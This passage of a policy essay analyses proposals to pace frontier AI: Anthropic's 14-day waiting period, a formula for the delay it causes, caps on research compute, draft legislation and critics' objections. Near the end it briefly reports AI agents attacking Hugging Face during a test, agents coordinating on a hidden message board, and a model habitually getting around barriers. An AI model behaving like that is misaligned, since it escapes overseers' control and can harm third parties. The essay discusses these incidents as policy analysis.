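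The proposal also closes a loophole. If the law covered only models that scored at least 3 points more than the one before, a company could make four models in a row, each 2 points better than the last, and never have to wait. The fourth would be 8 points above the starting point. To prevent this, annawang would compare each model with the last one to complete its wait. The second model would then be 4 points ahead and have to wait.

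A waiting period could block further training as well as use. annawang decided against this because it would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and because better algorithms would accumulate while training was paused.

### How much delay a wait would bring

With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a model's successor can become much more capable during a wait. Horizons grow about 9% in 14 days, 46% in 60 days and 77% in 90 days. An extra 14 days therefore covers only a small part of a typical step between models, while 90 days covers most of a doubling.

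But a wait of 60 days does not delay progress by 60 days, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as it would be with no AI, and the new one makes it 2.5 times as fast. In 60 days with the old model, the company does as much as unaided people would do in 120 days. With the new one it would have done 150 days' worth. It can make up the missing 30 days' worth in 12 days once the wait is over. More generally:

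delay = waiting period × (1 − research speed with old model / research speed with new model)

If the new model instead made research ten times as fast, the company would lose 48 days to the same wait. A waiting period therefore delays a company most after a large step, when people have the most to learn about the new model. It has little effect on a company that advances in small steps, and none on one whose models do not speed up its research.

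In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress to estimate the delay over many generations. Gould and Bostock used the group's latest model to ask about superintelligence. The table gives both sets of results.

| Policy | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
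|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges. He assumes, generously, that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. He also assumes that Anthropic keeps up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress. A mistake in the underlying model would affect both analyses, so they are not independent evidence.

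Lifland estimates that the six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A 14-day wait would put them off by two weeks. The pretraining delay has less effect because it happens once, while the 14-day wait applies to each new model. Research also continues during the pretraining delay, so the run that starts in January can use six more weeks of ideas.

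He still calls the 14 days "non-negligible" and thinks the practice is useful for Anthropic. That seems fair, because nobody has tried to keep a company's researchers away from its best model before, and an experiment could show where the rules are vague or easy to break.

### Caps on research compute

Lifland would rather limit the computing power a company may use for AI research. A company under such a cap could still use as many chips as it liked to serve customers, but fewer to try out new training methods.

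The usual alternative is to rely on safety cases, which are documented arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In Amodei's outline, a developer could not train or deploy a model above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match, and the government could block it if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, which he considers better than trusting companies to weigh their own risks. But he expects the decisions to be contested because the science of assessing such risks is immature. The AI Futures Project therefore argues against making safety cases the main method of pacing for now.

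A research cap avoids part of this problem because it applies all the time, so nobody has to prove that a particular model is dangerous before it takes effect. Somebody would eventually have to decide when to raise the cap and what people must learn first, but a wrong decision would change the speed of progress rather than allow one very large step.

Stein-Perlman also sees theft as a reason to cap research. If a company stops training stronger models but keeps inventing better methods, those methods accumulate. He thinks that if China stole them all, the pause would probably end at once and the next step could be very large. A cap on research leaves less to steal, and it keeps chips freed by a halt to large training runs from being used for experiments.

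The formula for software progress that Tadepalli used gives a rough estimate of the effect. With the same number of researchers, halving research compute would slow software progress to about 73% of its former rate (0.5^0.45), and cutting it to a tenth would slow progress to about 35%. Methods that had been getting six times as efficient each year would then get about 1.9 times as efficient. If the cap also covered the chips that ran the AI, it would restrain a company more as the company automated more of its research. If AI did all the research, cutting compute to a tenth would also cut labour to a tenth, and progress would slow to a tenth.

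The estimate depends on how well researchers can replace experiments with thought, which nobody knows for cuts this large.

Companies would also be tempted to cheat, for example by describing an experiment as safety research or by learning from tests on models that were officially serving customers. Inspectors would have to decide what each large computing job was really for, and some work, such as making models more reliable, serves both safety and capabilities. They would need the figures on computing power that Anthropic wants outside evaluators to monitor. But Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of those figures, so nobody has yet shown that outsiders can monitor them.

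### Limits in law

Any of these limits would be easier to keep if it applied to every company. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican supporter, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

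A limit on the growth of capability comes closest to fitting the argument for small steps, because it applies to the models themselves rather than to something used to produce them. It would also require an agreed scale. An allowance of ten index points a year could permit quite different gains in capability from one year to the next, because the points do not have a fixed size. A developer might also train a much stronger model and wait until the next year's allowance began to draw out its abilities. The model would measure within the limit, although the company could bring out its full abilities within days.

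Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the current rate, time horizons would double five times in that period, so a public horizon of 27 hours would become 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI that could replace a company's research staff to arrive in 2027, so by their forecasts a law passed early that year would take effect too late. Voluntary limits can start sooner, which is the best reason to try them despite their weaknesses.

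### Too short, or impossible without China

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, thinks Anthropic's offer is almost worthless. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's first essay, he thought Anthropic meant to slow down to 50. After seeing the 14 days, he changed the figure to 85, but he thinks the driver needs to stop.

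Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also does the arithmetic. If people have six more generations of models before they lose control, and each wait stops all progress, the delay is:

6 × 14 = 84 days

He considers both assumptions generous to Anthropic. The second certainly is, because research continues during the wait. In the example above, where each new model makes research 1.25 times as fast as the last one did, six waits of 14 days would cause a delay of about 17 days.

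Häggström concedes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic will not wait that long on its own. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any opportunity to delay that, whatever its competitors do. He belongs to a camp known as SURA, which wants AI companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness.

An older suspicion is that Anthropic does not mean to slow down at all. Earlier in 2026, the company called for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development but gave few details. Scientific American quoted Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who thought the call was not genuine and that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. The November measures are specific and require sacrifices from the company, so they are evidence against the strongest version of this suspicion. Besides delaying pretraining, Anthropic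 is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens it had already moved. But these measures do not show that it would accept a delay long enough to lose its position.

Lifland objects that companies in the United States cannot slow down for long enough to get the risk very low without losing their lead over China. He thinks this would take many years of slower progress, because people are not within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He therefore considers an international agreement probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as possible without letting the United States fall behind.

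Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are enormous, and that AI can be built safely. He writes that if Anthropic stopped believing it could be built safely, it would stop building it. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which matters to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

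A 90-day wait also postpones those cures, so Amodei must accept that some delay is worthwhile. He and Häggström disagree about how likely disaster is at the present speed, and about how much a short delay would reduce that risk. Someone who thinks Anthropic's plan will probably end in catastrophe will accept years of lost benefits, while someone who thinks careful work can make the risk very small will accept only as much delay as that work needs.

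The objection about China is much stronger against a long pause than against a waiting period. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A delay of two to five months, as in Lifland's estimates, would use up a large part of a six-month lead but leave most of a twelve-month one. A delay of many years would be longer than either lead.

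In his first essay, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Gould and Bostock point out that his current proposals would add much less time than that. A year or two is also longer than America's lead over China, unless China slows down as well or American controls on chip exports hold it back. Amodei wants tighter export controls alongside talks with China, and his plan seems to need at least one of them to succeed.

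### What researchers would do with the time

Amodei accepts that slowing down is pointless if nobody uses the time well. He thinks it made little sense in 2023, when a widely signed letter called for a pause, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares trying to learn about alignment from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models offer almost endless insight into how AI goes wrong. Researchers could use a slowdown to study those failures and improve alignment, and the public would have longer to decide how it wants people to use AI.

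This is a reasonable account of why time is worth more now. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated, misunderstood how the scorer worked and sacrificed themselves for the group, and nobody could have studied that in a model from 2023. But the account is in tension with Amodei's optimism. If the models of 2023 were too different to reveal much about those of 2026, the same may be true of today's models and those of 2029. Studying today's models is useful for the next few steps, and perhaps not beyond them. That is a reason to spread the extra time over many generations, as a waiting period does, rather than spend it all on one model.

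Short waits also suit only some kinds of study. annawang expects more capable models to have problems that are harder to find quickly, such as those that appear when many agents work together, a task lasts a long time or a model has a lasting memory. The wait might therefore need to grow. OpenAI stopped its tests more than seven weeks after the first sign of its agents' message board. At that speed, a 14-day wait would end long before a company understood what it had seen.

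Neither version of the wait would have prevented the attack, because it happened during a test, and companies may still run tests while they wait. A developer that used the extra days to run bigger and more aggressive tests without better isolation could make such an accident more likely.

A rule that allowed only safety tests during the waiting period would also delay the discovery of problems that those tests miss. OpenAI's ordinary tests missed its long-running model's habit of getting around barriers, which the company discovered by using the model internally. Anthropic's exemption for safety and security work may help, since its safety researchers can give a new model real tasks, watch how it behaves, and report what they find before their colleagues use it to help build the next one.

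For now, a company decides whether outsiders hear what it learned during a wait. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei proposes embedded evaluators as a remedy, noting that banks sometimes have government supervisors working alongside their staff. METR's assessment of Anthropic came close to this arrangement, but the company still redacted most of the key evidence. If evaluators cannot publish what a company learned during a wait, its rivals may have to spend their own waits learning the same thing.
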